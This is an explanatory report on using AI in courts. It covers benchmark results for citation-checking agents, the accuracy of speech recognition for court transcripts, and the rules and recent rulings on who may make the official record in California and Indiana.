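A court that wants fewer false citations could make citations easier to check instead of increasing penalties. Liu and colleagues tested whether software agents can do the checking, using 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 1,000 came from real appeal briefs, with errors inserted into half of them, and 300 were descriptions of court holdings written by language models. The agents could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and take notes.

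On the 390 excerpts reserved for testing, an agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision in one number, was 55.0%. Both figures come from the same excerpts, so they imply the precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41, or 41%

That matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. For a paralegal reading the agent's flags, about six in ten would be false alarms. A production agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8, had a better F1 score of 68.8%, but it got there by flagging less and missing more. For every 100 real errors, the two would produce roughly the following, if each error they catch produces one flag:

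| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 84 | 63 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms | About 120 | About 20 |

The better choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Someone reviewing a brief before filing might accept the extra false alarms, since each takes only minutes to dismiss. A court screening thousands of filings might prefer the tool that raises fewer, as long as nobody assumes that a brief without flags has been verified.

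The results also vary with the kind of error:

| Error | GPT-5 agent found | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Page numbers are the weakest point, mainly because free copies of decisions often lack them. The GPT-5 result is also unstable. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives a figure of only 18.2% for wrong pages in an earlier run.

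Gaps in free databases also cause false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged almost two-thirds. A law firm that connected the same agent to Westlaw or Lexis would probably see fewer false alarms, but a self-represented litigant with only free sources could not do this.

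The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation or searching a decision for a phrase. Excerpts averaged about 3.5 citations, so a 20-citation brief would need almost 90 steps at the same rate. That is far less work than four hours of reading, but the agent reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts and often repeated searches that had already failed. Liu and colleagues did not test the agents on whole briefs, and the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

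### Whether a real case supports the claim

Two other 2026 studies test only the most laborious part of the check. They give the model the source text and ask whether it supports the claim. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used a language model to help write 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. Some were true, some contradicted the decision, and some added details that the decision did not mention. Seven models then read the full decision and classified each claim.

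The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the same model appears to have written the claims. Across all seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted were wrongly marked as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that had no basis in the decision. In one example, a claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited the traffic law only by number, and many models used information from outside the decision to fill in what the law covers. The description was legally correct, but a reader could not confirm it from the decision.

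Verma's test was harder because models had to check whether one particular page supported the claim. When a citation gave the right case but the wrong page, models caught between 52% and 83% of the errors in legal briefs, a higher share than in court opinions. They also rejected some valid citations. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of the wrong pages in briefs but flagged 14.4% of the correct citations.

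That false-alarm rate matters more when errors are rare. Suppose the bakery's 20-citation brief cites one wrong page. On average, the model would flag 0.82 wrong citations and 2.7 correct ones (14.4% of 19), so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. Stricter instructions raised GPT-5's detection of wrong pages in briefs from 77% to 91%, but they also raised the share of valid citations it flagged from 14.4% to 22.5%.

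The models' explanations can make the paralegal's job harder. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation referred to an express statement that was not on the page. One page that it approved as support for a rule about misleading statements was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. An ordinary text search would catch many of these errors, because when GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time.

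## Turning courtroom speech into text

Testimony has no written original, so a transcript can't be checked the way a paralegal checks a quotation from a court decision, by searching the decision for the words. Anyone who doubts a transcript has to go back to a recording, if the court made one, or ask the people who were in the room. Stenographers and speech recognition software tend to make different mistakes, and the usual measure of accuracy does not show which mistakes matter.

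### How a stenographer makes a transcript

Suppose the bakery's case has reached trial and the oven manufacturer's engineer is testifying. The stenographer types on a machine with about two dozen keys, pressing several at once. Each stroke records a sound, usually a syllable. The left hand types the syllable's opening consonants, the thumbs its vowel, and the right hand its closing consonants. "Thermostat" might take three strokes instead of the ten on an ordinary keyboard, so a trained stenographer can keep up with people who speak more than 200 words a minute.

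Software looks up the strokes in a dictionary that the stenographer has built over years, and English text appears on a screen almost immediately. Before the trial, the stenographer can add the names of the witnesses, companies and oven parts. A stroke that is not in the dictionary usually appears as a meaningless string of letters, which is easy to spot later, but a mistyped stroke that matches another word is harder to notice.

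The stenographer also marks every change of speaker. If the engineer mumbles a part number, or two lawyers talk at once, the stenographer can interrupt and ask the speaker to repeat it. After the hearing, the stenographer edits the text, often with a backup recording, and certifies it.

### How software makes a transcript

Machine transcription starts with microphones. Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts* describes a courtroom with microphones at the judge's bench and the witness box, and flat ones on each side's table and at the jury box. An editor can listen to one microphone at a time to pick up words that would be lost in a single recording of the whole room.

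The sound then goes through speech recognition. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that older systems used three separate models: one to identify speech sounds, one to turn the sounds into written characters, and one to choose likely sequences of words. Newer systems do all of this in a single model, and the fastest can transcribe a recording in a few thousandths of its playing time, or well under a minute for an hour of testimony.

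To label speakers, the software splits the recording where the voice seems to change, calculates a numerical profile of the voice in each stretch and groups stretches with similar profiles. This produces labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and a person or another program has to attach the names. If each person has a separate microphone, the software can tell speakers apart by microphone instead. A one-word interruption such as "Objection" gives the software little sound from which to calculate a profile, and when people talk over each other, their profiles get mixed.

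Finally, a human editor compares the draft with the recording, slowing it down or replaying it where necessary. According to Harrington and colleagues, typing a transcript from scratch takes four to ten times as long as the recording lasts. A machine draft can remove much of that typing, but an editor who listens to everything at normal speed still needs at least an hour for each hour of testimony.

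### What the word error rate counts

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with a reference transcript that a person has prepared:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (added words) and N the number of words in the reference transcript. At a word error rate of 2%, the transcript of a 9,000-word hour of testimony has about 180 errors, or three a minute.

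The formula gives every error the same weight. If a witness says "he did not sign" and the transcript reads "he did sign", the software has dropped one of four words, so the error rate for that sentence is 25%. Over the full hour of testimony, the same mistake adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the rate. Harrington and colleagues give the example of "I was at home". Transcribing it as "I was home" or as "I was not at home" counts as one error in either case, but only the second could destroy an alibi.

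Differences that don't change the meaning can also raise the error rate. Writing "going to" for "gonna" counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion.

The word error rate may not count a wrong speaker label, because the formula compares only the spoken words. Suppose the engineer says "I knew it would overheat" and the transcript gives the line to the bakery's owner. The word error rate is zero, but the transcript attributes a damaging admission to the wrong side. Researchers measure speaker labelling separately, so a buyer who reads that a product is 98% accurate should ask whether that figure covers the labels.

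### Why the stenographers' exam is not a fair comparison

The National Court Reporters Association's basic certification, the Registered Professional Reporter, requires at least 95% accuracy on three five-minute dictations. The fastest, testimony at 225 words a minute, contains 1,125 words, so a candidate can make about 56 errors and still pass. Software with a 2% word error rate appears to do much better than this standard requires.

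But the exam sets a minimum for entering the profession, while a word error rate is usually an average over a set of recordings. Candidates cannot interrupt the speaker as they could in court, and they transcribe from their own notes without checking a recording. The speeds also differ, since 9,000 words an hour is only 150 words a minute. The examiners also penalise some punctuation mistakes that most word error rates ignore.

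A fair test would have a stenographer and software transcribe the same hearings, have a person edit both transcripts, and count the remaining errors, including words attributed to the wrong speaker. No recent published study seems to have done this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Oversight of AI in Courts Act*, a bill from March 2026, would create a federal task force whose work would include assessing the accuracy of speech recognition in courts.

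### Errors in spontaneous speech

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Harrington and colleagues at York and Cambridge. They tested CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's free Whisper model, in much easier conditions than a trial. They used conversations recorded in a quiet room, with each speaker wearing his own microphone, and cut the recordings into single-speaker extracts of about five minutes. The speakers were thirteen men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester, some from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds.

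The software still made 1,341 errors, about 20 a minute, which affected around 10% of the transcripts' content. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, deletions 37% and insertions 4%. Almost nine in ten substitutions changed the meaning, though not always in an important way. Some of the changes would be serious in testimony:

| Spoken | Transcribed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I did look at that" | "I didn't look at that" | Reverses the statement |
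| "both of us" | "both of you" | Removes the speaker from the event |
| "When's he coming?" | "When did you come in?" | Asks a different question |
| "York" | "New York" | Changes the place |
| "Barnoldswick" (a town) | "battles were considered" | Produces nonsense, which is easy to notice |

Just over a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning but made sense in context and sounded like the original words. An editor could easily miss these errors, and there were about 210 of them in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute. The software was also inconsistent with names. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13, so an editor who sees a name spelled correctly on one page cannot assume it will be right on the next.

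The software also rarely marked where its transcript was uncertain. The researchers could not understand 69 passages. The software wrote words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

The 10% figure is not a standard word error rate. The researchers counted a run of wrong words, such as "some of us" for "summer's", as one error instead of three, and left out the unintelligible passages. Both choices make the figure lower. They also counted hesitations and fillers such as "yeah", which many transcripts omit on purpose. These account for roughly one error in seven, so excluding them would lower the figure only to about 9%.

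Other software may do better. Harrington and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which the best systems have an average word error rate of around 4.4%. In 2005 the best systems had rates of 20% to 30%. The top system on the leaderboard has a rate of about 2% on people reading aloud but 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, so accuracy on read speech is a poor guide to accuracy on a cross-examination.

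### Accent, overlapping speech and silence

The 2026 study had no speakers with a standard accent, so it cannot show how many of the errors were due to accent. Harrington's earlier study, from 2023, found that software did worse on West Yorkshire English than on standard southern English. Most errors for the southern speakers were missing words, while most for the Yorkshire speakers were wrong words, such as "Giza" for "dessert". A 2025 study of Newcastle English traced most errors to pronunciation, including vowels that differ from those of standard southern English.

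Researchers often attribute these gaps to training recordings that contain too few speakers of the accent. The best-known American comparison, published by Allison Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers across five commercial systems. Those systems are now obsolete, so the figures should not be applied to current ones. But any remaining gap would matter in court, because an editor with a fixed amount of time per hour of audio would probably leave more errors in the testimony of witnesses whose speech the software transcribes least accurately.

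Background noise, distance from the microphone, emotional speech and overlapping voices also make speech recognition less accurate. Courtrooms have all of these. Lawyers often object while a witness is still answering, and the judge may then need to know exactly how much of the answer the jury heard.

Some models also write text when nobody is speaking. Because they have learned to produce likely words from sound, they may fill a pause or the rustle of paper with a plausible sentence. In 2024 another study led by Koenecke found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper transcripts, more often when the recordings contained long pauses. CrisperWhisper's developers say that it greatly reduces this problem, and Harrington and colleagues found only one similar error, a fifteen-word passage that appeared twice. The software did more damage by leaving out eleven seconds of speech, or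 about 50 words. But extracts of one person talking probably contain few long silences, whereas a courtroom may be silent for a minute while a witness reads a document.

### Tests on court recordings

The most encouraging result comes from Ireland's Courts Service, which tested a system on recordings from courthouses across the country. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), it made 585 errors in more than 30,000 words that people had checked. The Courts Service gives the word error rate as 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%. Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents.

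This result is more relevant to courts than those from the Bradford and Leicester conversations, but the Courts Service was testing its own project, and the average can be low even if a few recordings are very bad. The service does not plan to use the system for official transcripts. Judges and staff in a small pilot will use it to find passages in long recordings, and will be told to check the text against the audio. An error rate of 2% matters much less for that purpose, since users can listen to a passage once they find it.

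Results were worse in a test on legal speech two years earlier. Garneau and Bolduc (2024), in *The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems*, ran systems from Amazon, Google and OpenAI on more than 30 hours of French recordings from Quebec. About 24 hours came from a public inquiry and the rest from judges reading their decisions aloud. Word error rates ranged from 12% to 18%, measured against court reporters' transcripts. OpenAI's Whisper did best on the judgments, with 12%, but had 18% on the inquiry, where witnesses were answering questions.

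French spelling probably made these error rates look worse. *Présente* and *présentes* sound the same, but writing one for the other counts as a full error, the same as writing *avocat* (lawyer) in its place. When Garneau and Bolduc compared the sounds of the wrong words with those of the correct ones, many of the closest matches were mistakes of gender, number or verb tense. More distant matches were mostly names, slang and dialect. An editor could correct many of the grammatical errors without the recording, but would need it to correct a wrong name.

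The table applies each published rate to an hour of speech, taken as 9,000 words, to show how much correction is involved. It does not rank the systems, because the tests used different languages, recordings and counting rules.

| Test | Error rate | Errors in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Irish court recordings, 2026 | 2.2% | About 200 |
| Top leaderboard system on spontaneous speech, 2026 | 5–12% | 450–1,080 |
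| Bradford and Leicester conversations, 2026 | About 10% | About 900 |
| Quebec legal recordings, 2024 | 12–18% | 1,080–1,620 |

In April 2026 the courts service for England and Wales announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe, a government tool, could transcribe hearings accurately enough for legal use. AI Spectrum India reports that outside companies currently produce Crown Court transcripts and that victims often pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for one. The study may soon provide better evidence, but the courts service does not appear to have published any results yet.

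Probation officers already use Justice Transcribe to take meeting notes. The National Audit Office estimated that it could save them 450,000 hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*. But Harrington and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Justice regularly reports the number of meetings and the time saved, not accuracy, so the tool's success in probation is weak evidence that it is ready for court.

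Lawyers are also starting to use such software for their own notes. *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Court let six barristers record proceedings instead of taking notes by hand. Mistakes in private notes are less serious than mistakes in the official record, but notes can become evidence. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of transcription tools is affecting the integrity of written documents and poses "significant risks" for family justice.

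### The Indiana transcript with the wrong speakers

On 23 July 2026 the Court of Appeals of Indiana decided *Williams v. State*, an appeal by a man who had received a 40-year prison sentence after selling drugs to someone who then died of an overdose. In a footnote, the court complained that the trial transcript was "far from the best". The transcript contained typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions and objections, as well as errors in the names of witnesses and lawyers. *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026), a post on the criminal law blog Simple Justice, quotes the footnote at length.

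It also attributed several speeches to the wrong people. It labelled a motion that presumably came from the prosecution as the judge's words, a defence objection as the bailiff's, and the prosecution's closing argument as the judge's. Even if every word of that closing argument had been correct, giving a word error rate of zero, the transcript would still have shown the judge urging the jury to convict. The *Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure* require the transcript to identify all speakers properly, with the judge shown as "THE COURT".

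The appeal judges could work out from context who had probably spoken, and decided that the errors did not prevent them from reviewing the case. Context helps less when a witness's "yes" becomes "no", or when two witnesses give similar accounts. Simple Justice adds that a lawyer who takes over a case for the appeal cannot tell which parts of the transcript are accurate, because that lawyer was not at the trial.

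Reports disagree about who wrote the decision. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* names Judge Paul Felix, while the linguistics blog Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) names Judge Jeffrey L. Marchal. Felix is the more likely author because he sits on the appeal court. Marchal may have been the judge at Williams's trial, since the first page of an opinion from two weeks later, Felix (2026), *Akeenen Hunt v. State of Indiana*, names the trial judge before the author.

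In the footnote, the court said that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript and that anyone who uses such tools must proofread the result. The court inferred the possible use of AI from the types of error and did not identify any software. A careless human typist working from a poor recording could also confuse speakers, though attributing a whole closing argument to the judge would be a strange mistake for someone who was listening.

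Language Log considers it almost certain that the court reporter used a speech-to-text program to draft the transcript and failed to correct the draft. It objects to calling such programs "generative AI" because, although they use techniques similar to those in chatbots, they identify words and speakers in a recording rather than compose new text. A reader replied that many speech recognition models now share the basic design of chatbots, that some products include a language model, and that the reporter might have used an AI assistant to revise the draft.

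The technical boundary between types of software has blurred, but the type still affects where an editor should look for errors. Speaker labels can be wrong even when every word is right, so proofreading for spelling and grammar will not catch the mistake. A chatbot used to "improve" a draft could change the wording anywhere, and the result would still read fluently. In both cases, the editor needs to compare the transcript with the recording.

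### Editing AI drafts in Ohio

According to Court News Ohio, Tina Riedel, the court reporter in Lawrence County, Ohio, uses audio recordings and a speech-to-text program instead of a shorthand machine. She attends every hearing in Judge Andrew Ballard's courtroom to check that the microphones and recording software are working. When someone orders a transcript, she puts the audio file into the speech-to-text program, which drafts an hour's hearing in less than 15 minutes. She then corrects the draft while listening to the whole recording.

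Riedel and Ballard estimate that this has roughly halved the time she needs to finish a transcript. If an hour of audio used to take her four to ten hours, it would now take two to five. Both are satisfied users and their estimate doesn't come from a timed comparison, but a saving of that size is plausible and matters to a court with deadlines. Riedel has 40 days to deliver a transcript for an appeal, with two possible extensions of 40 days each, and one recent request covered eight pre-trial hearings and a trial.

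The software does worst on fast exchanges, such as a lawyer questioning a witness. Riedel often deletes those parts of the draft and retypes them from the recording. Questions and answers make up much of a trial, so a court with many contested hearings might save less time than one that mostly needs transcripts of long speeches or rulings. Ballard says the technology is "nowhere close" to the accuracy needed for a certified record and could not replace Riedel.

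Listening to the full recording is the best available check, but reviewers who read the draft as they listen can miss errors, because people are more likely to hear a phrase they have just read, an effect linguists call priming. Harrington and colleagues made reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, and despite their training in phonetics they missed several errors in the first rounds. In a separate pilot study with good audio, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrongly transcribed place names and pronouns.

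Riedel has an advantage over those participants because she was at the hearing and knows who was speaking. An outside editor who receives only the audio and the draft lacks that advantage. A court could reduce the risk by having someone transcribe random passages without seeing the draft and comparing the results, much as a law firm can test a deposition digest. Names, numbers, negatives and changes of speaker need the closest comparison because one error in any of them can change what a witness said or who said it.

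## Who may make the official court record

Even a perfectly accurate transcript is not official unless it comes from someone authorised to make it. If a law student typed every word of a trial correctly, the parties still could not use the transcript as the record for an appeal. Speech recognition software also lacks this authority, and courts are still working out how much of the authorised person's job it may do.

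### What makes a transcript official

An official record needs an authorised officer, an oath, safe custody of the original, a certificate and a way to correct mistakes. In the federal trial courts, section 753 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code sets most of these requirements. Until 1982 the section also required a court reporter to attend every session. According to the amendment notes at Counsel Stack, Congress then allowed electronic sound recording or any other method, subject to approval by the presiding judge and the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Congress kept the certificate requirement.

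Suppose the court records the bakery's trial on audio and the manufacturer orders a transcript. According to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Reporting Program*, a court-designated private transcription service types it and files a certified copy with the clerk. The typist may never have been in the courtroom. Sometimes a reporter certifies the audio itself. vLex's *Certificate of Official Court Reporter* reproduces a form used for arraignments, pleas and sentencings. On it, the reporter confirms that they played the recording back and found it clear enough to transcribe "without undue difficulty".

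Courts presume that a certified transcript is correct, so a party who believes that the typist dropped a "not" has to prove it. That can be hard without the audio. In an opinion on FindLaw, a federal appeals court wrote that the reporter must file either a transcript or a recording of pleas and sentencings, and that a litigant is not automatically entitled to both. Under section 753, as published on FindLaw, anyone may inspect the original notes at the clerk's office for free, but few people can read a stenographer's shorthand.

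Even a stenographer's text is unofficial until the stenographer has reviewed and certified it. Some stenographers give lawyers a live, unedited feed during the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Transcript Format* requires the label "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only" on every page of that text and bars the stenographer from attaching a certificate. Courts could treat unedited machine drafts the same way.

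Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30 lets the party that arranges a deposition choose the recording method, and the other side can add a second one at its own expense. Unlike at trial, the officer seals the record and sends it to the lawyer who arranged the deposition, who must protect it from loss and tampering. The officer normally keeps the notes or a copy of the recording.

Under Rule 32, a party must object to an error in a deposition transcript promptly after it discovers the error or should have discovered it. Rule 30 does not prescribe how the officer turns a recording into text, so it seems to allow a machine draft as long as the officer can honestly certify the final version.

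### Recording, drafting and certifying

Arguments about replacing court reporters with AI often run together three separate decisions. A court can let a machine record the hearing, let software draft the transcript, or accept a transcript that no person has certified. Courts can allow one of these without allowing the others:

| Example | What captures the speech | Who or what drafts the text | Who certifies it |
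|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trial with a stenographer | Stenographer | Stenographer | Stenographer |
| Federal trial with audio recording | Recording equipment | Transcription service | Transcriber |
| Lawrence County, Ohio | Recording equipment | Speech recognition | Court reporter, after correcting the draft |
| Indiana mental health pilot | Recording equipment | Speech recognition and a language model | The pilot's rules do not require a certificate |

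The largest recent dispute was in California, over whether courts could record hearings at all. Many other courts settled that question long before AI could draft a usable transcript.

### California's limits on recording

California's legislature first authorised courts to employ shorthand reporters in 1861, and state law still assumes that a reporter will attend a civil hearing if a party asks for one. But after deep budget cuts, many trial courts stopped providing reporters in ordinary civil cases, according to *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* (Guerrero, 2026), a unanimous opinion by the state's chief justice. Parties who wanted a record had to hire a private reporter, for up to $3,300 a day according to a Los Angeles court statement reproduced by First Legal.

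Parties generally could not ask for a recording instead. Section 69957 of the Government Code allows electronic recording, when no reporter is available, in misdemeanours, infractions and "limited" civil cases, generally those worth up to $35,000. It bars courts from using a recording to make the record in other cases. A court could therefore record a traffic ticket hearing, but not a child custody hearing or a hearing on the bakery's $200,000 claim.

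Without a record, an appeal often fails, because the appeals court presumes that the judgment is correct and the party appealing must use the record to show an error. As in the federal courts, a written statement that the trial judge approves can replace a missing transcript, but preparing one takes several steps. In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that such a statement was not an adequate substitute for a transcript. It also held that a trial court that left parties to hire their own reporters had to provide a free one to people with fee waivers who asked.

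In many courts, a litigant would request a reporter, arrive for the hearing and learn that none was available. The litigant then had to either postpone the hearing, perhaps for months and with no guarantee of a reporter next time, or go ahead without a record. A San Diego legal aid lawyer said that more than half of her organisation's clients in this position went ahead. This is understandable for someone who needs a restraining order or child support, but they may lose the chance to appeal.

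The California Access to Justice Commission reported that, in the year to 31 March 2024, courts provided no means of creating an official transcript for over one million hearings and trials in unlimited civil, family and probate cases. It estimated that litigants in more than 70% of such proceedings had no access to a transcript. Some parties may have paid for a private reporter, so the number of hearings with no record at all could be lower. Santa Clara's court mentions private reporters as an exception in its own count of more than 56,000 hearings in 2023.

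In Los Angeles, more than 332,000 hearings had no verbatim record in 2023. The following year, the average was 1,571 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County's top judge clears way for electronic recording in courts* (2024). Most hearings never lead to an appeal, so these figures don't show how many people lost one because they had no record.

The Los Angeles Times' *No transcript, no appeal* (2024) reports that a 2023 bill to allow more recording stalled after court reporters and their unions opposed it. Under a later bill by Assemblymember Diane Papan, litigants who could not afford a reporter and wanted a recording would have had to request it in writing at least a day before the hearing. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that people without lawyers were unlikely to know about this option. The bill died in the state Senate in 2025, and Papan withdrew it before a vote when it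 returned in 2026, according to the Mountain View Voice.

Meanwhile, some courts acted without the legislature. In September 2024 the Los Angeles court authorised recording in family, probate and civil hearings that involved fundamental rights, if a party wanted a record and could not get a reporter. The judge also had to find that the hearing raised significant issues and should not be delayed. The Santa Clara and Contra Costa courts issued similar orders, but San Diego's did not. In December two legal aid organisations, Family Violence Appellate Project and Bay Area Legal Aid, asked the state Supreme Court to order all four courts to provide records. Family Violence Appellate Project said that, because no verbatim record existed, it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors who wanted to appeal.

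### The ruling of 10 August 2026

The court ruled for the legal aid organisations, relying on an old common-law power to adapt procedures for people who cannot afford them. California judges had already used this power to waive fees and to excuse a poor litigant from posting an injunction bond, even though the bond protects the other side. Guerrero reasoned that only a very plain statement from the legislature could restrict the power, and section 69957 contains nothing about people who have no other way to get a record. Trial courts must therefore read an exception into the section.

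If a civil litigant who cannot afford a private reporter asks for a record, the court must provide a reporter or, if none is available, record the hearing. Judges have no discretion to refuse. This duty goes further than the 2024 orders because it is not limited to cases about fundamental rights. The opinion sets no fixed poverty line, and someone who can pay ordinary court fees may still qualify because private reporters are so expensive.

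The statute still bars recording in these cases whenever the court can provide a reporter. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) points out that the ruling does not rest on the state or federal constitution. In principle, the legislature could therefore try to override it with a clearer ban. Guerrero warned that such a ban might unlawfully interfere with the courts' powers, but did not decide the question.

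Community Legal Aid SoCal's *California Supreme Court Issues Landmark Decision on Equal Access to Justice* (2026) rightly calls the decision a "sweeping victory", but the court's duty begins only when a litigant asks. The objection to Papan's bill applies here too, since a person without a lawyer may not know to ask for a record until it is too late to make one.

### Who turns the recording into a transcript

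The ruling guarantees access to a record but does not settle who should transcribe it, who pays for the transcript or whether software may write the first draft. A recording helps a litigant much less if the appeals court requires a transcript the litigant cannot afford. *California's court recording mandate leaves questions unanswered* (Moghtaderi, 2026) also lists affordability and accommodations for people with disabilities as unresolved problems.

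Los Angeles already distinguishes machine text from an official transcript. The court's recording contractor, For The Record, offers speech-to-text transcripts of some recorded hearings. On its ordering page, *The Superior Court of California, Los Angeles County*, it describes them as a tool for searching and reviewing what happened. Customers cannot submit them to the court as official transcripts, and an appeal requires a certified transcript. Fee waivers cover the clerk's fee for transcripts of official recordings in some smaller appeals. It is less clear who will pay in the family and larger civil cases that courts must now record.

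The ruling may also leave out people who can afford a private reporter but cannot find one. The 2024 orders covered them if fundamental rights were at stake and the judge made the other required findings. Four days after the ruling, the Santa Clara County Superior Court withdrew its order and said it would follow the Supreme Court's opinion instead (*Order Rescinding the General Order re Operation of Electronic Recording Equipment*, 2026). A parent there with enough money but no available reporter may therefore have lost the right to request a recording. This result would be odd, and a court or the legislature may have to correct it.

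Los Angeles has set up a process for using the new right. *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings* (Dangelantonio, 2026) reported in November that people in certain cases can ask for an official audio record if no official reporter is present and they cannot afford a private one.

### A reporter in the room or a recording

Court reporters mainly argue that a person in the room can prevent gaps in the record by asking a witness to speak up or telling similar voices apart. In declarations for the California case, several reporters and a family lawyer said that courtroom microphones missed speakers, long passages were unintelligible, and staff monitoring the equipment were busy with other duties. When Los Angeles began recording more hearings in 2024, the local reporters' association told LAist that the change was a "hasty decision" that would not guarantee anyone's ability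 to appeal.

Court recordings sometimes fail. The JCR's *Representative Cases of Electronic and Digital Recording Failures* (2023), a list from a court reporting publication, includes a bail hearing for Darrell Brooks, who later drove into a Christmas parade in Wisconsin and killed six people. When someone requested a transcript to find out why Brooks had been free, the requester learned that the court had not recorded the hearing. Another example is *Cleveland v. McGervey*, the Ohio case in which the audio started late.

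These examples show that recording needs supervision, but not how often it fails. The Los Angeles court gives a more useful figure, although it has an interest in the outcome. It says its appellate division hears about 500 appeals a year on electronic recordings "with no issues". Those appeals come from misdemeanours, infractions and smaller civil cases, which are often simpler than a long trial with several lawyers, so they are good evidence that recording works for short hearings but weaker evidence about complex trials.

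Reporters' organisations also blamed the shortage partly on the courts' hiring and spending decisions. They expected more reporters to become available as California accepted licences from other states, tested remote reporting and certified voice writers. Voice writers dictate what people say instead of typing it, and they need much less training. A San Diego court reporter said he knew of no recent case in which his court had failed to meet a timely request from someone with a fee waiver. The courts replied that they had tried hard to recruit and that the number of licensed reporters had been falling for years.

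Legal aid groups argued that the cause didn't matter to a client who had a hearing that day and no reporter. Guerrero agreed, writing that a recording "is better than no record at all", but did not compare the accuracy of the two methods. That argument is convincing for the hearings in the case, but it does not show that a court with enough reporters should replace them with recording equipment, as opponents of the 2023 bill feared courts would.

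Courts can also use both recording and reporters. The Mendocino Voice points out that a recorded hearing can still get a certified transcript later, and Tina Riedel, a reporter in Ohio, works from recordings. A court that records hearings when it has no reporter will still need people to watch the equipment and to transcribe the hearings that lead to appeals.

### AI transcripts in Indiana's mental health appeals

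Indiana has gone further than California by letting appeals proceed on AI-made transcripts. The project covers temporary mental health commitments in Marion County, which includes Indianapolis. These commitments can last up to 90 days, but an ordinary appeal takes about 150 days before judges start writing an opinion, so courts often dismissed the appeals because the commitment had already ended.

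*Involuntary Commitments, Artificial Intelligence & Expedited Appeals* (Pachmayr, 2025) describes the system. Speech recognition from The Record Exchange turns the hearing into text, and an Anthropic model then revises the text using medical and legal reference material. The process takes minutes. The revision may correct drug names and diagnoses that were transcribed incorrectly, but it could also change a witness's words in the transcript. Neither Pachmayr, who is clerk of the state's appellate courts, nor the orders governing the pilot give an error rate.

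The pilot's transcripts come with safeguards that ordinary ones lack. Under the Indiana Supreme Court's *Order Establishing the Marion County Expedited Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project* (2024), the clerk files the AI-generated "interim transcript" with a link to the recording, and lawyers must cite both the page and the timestamp. A judge who doubts a passage can listen to it. If the transcript is inadequate, the parties can leave the fast track and get a traditional one from the court reporter. The pilot's rules do not require anyone to correct or certify the interim transcript, although the notice-of-appeal form still includes a standard request for a certified transcript.

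The pilot began in September 2024. Its first seven appeals averaged 30.85 days from notice of appeal to decision, compared with 143.3 days for similar appeals in 2023. But the pilot changed much more than the transcript. Each main brief could have only 4,200 words instead of 14,000, lawyers had much less time to write, and the appeals could address only whether the evidence was sufficient. Six judges also volunteered to hear the cases and aimed to decide each one in about a week.

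Slides from the project, in the South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Preserving the Court Record*, make it possible to estimate where the savings came from. They also show that the 143.3-day average included 12 dismissals among 30 appeals. A separate figure of 193 days from notice to opinion is a better comparison, because the pilot cases ended in opinions. In this table, the time from the last brief to the opinion is what remains after subtracting the other stages:

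| Stage | 2023 appeals | Pilot | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the transcript | 47.6 days | 7 days | 40.6 |
| Writing the briefs | 89.6 days | 16.2 days | 73.4 |
| Last brief to opinion | 55.9 days | 8.6 days | 47.3 |
| Total | 193 days | 31.75 days | About 161 |

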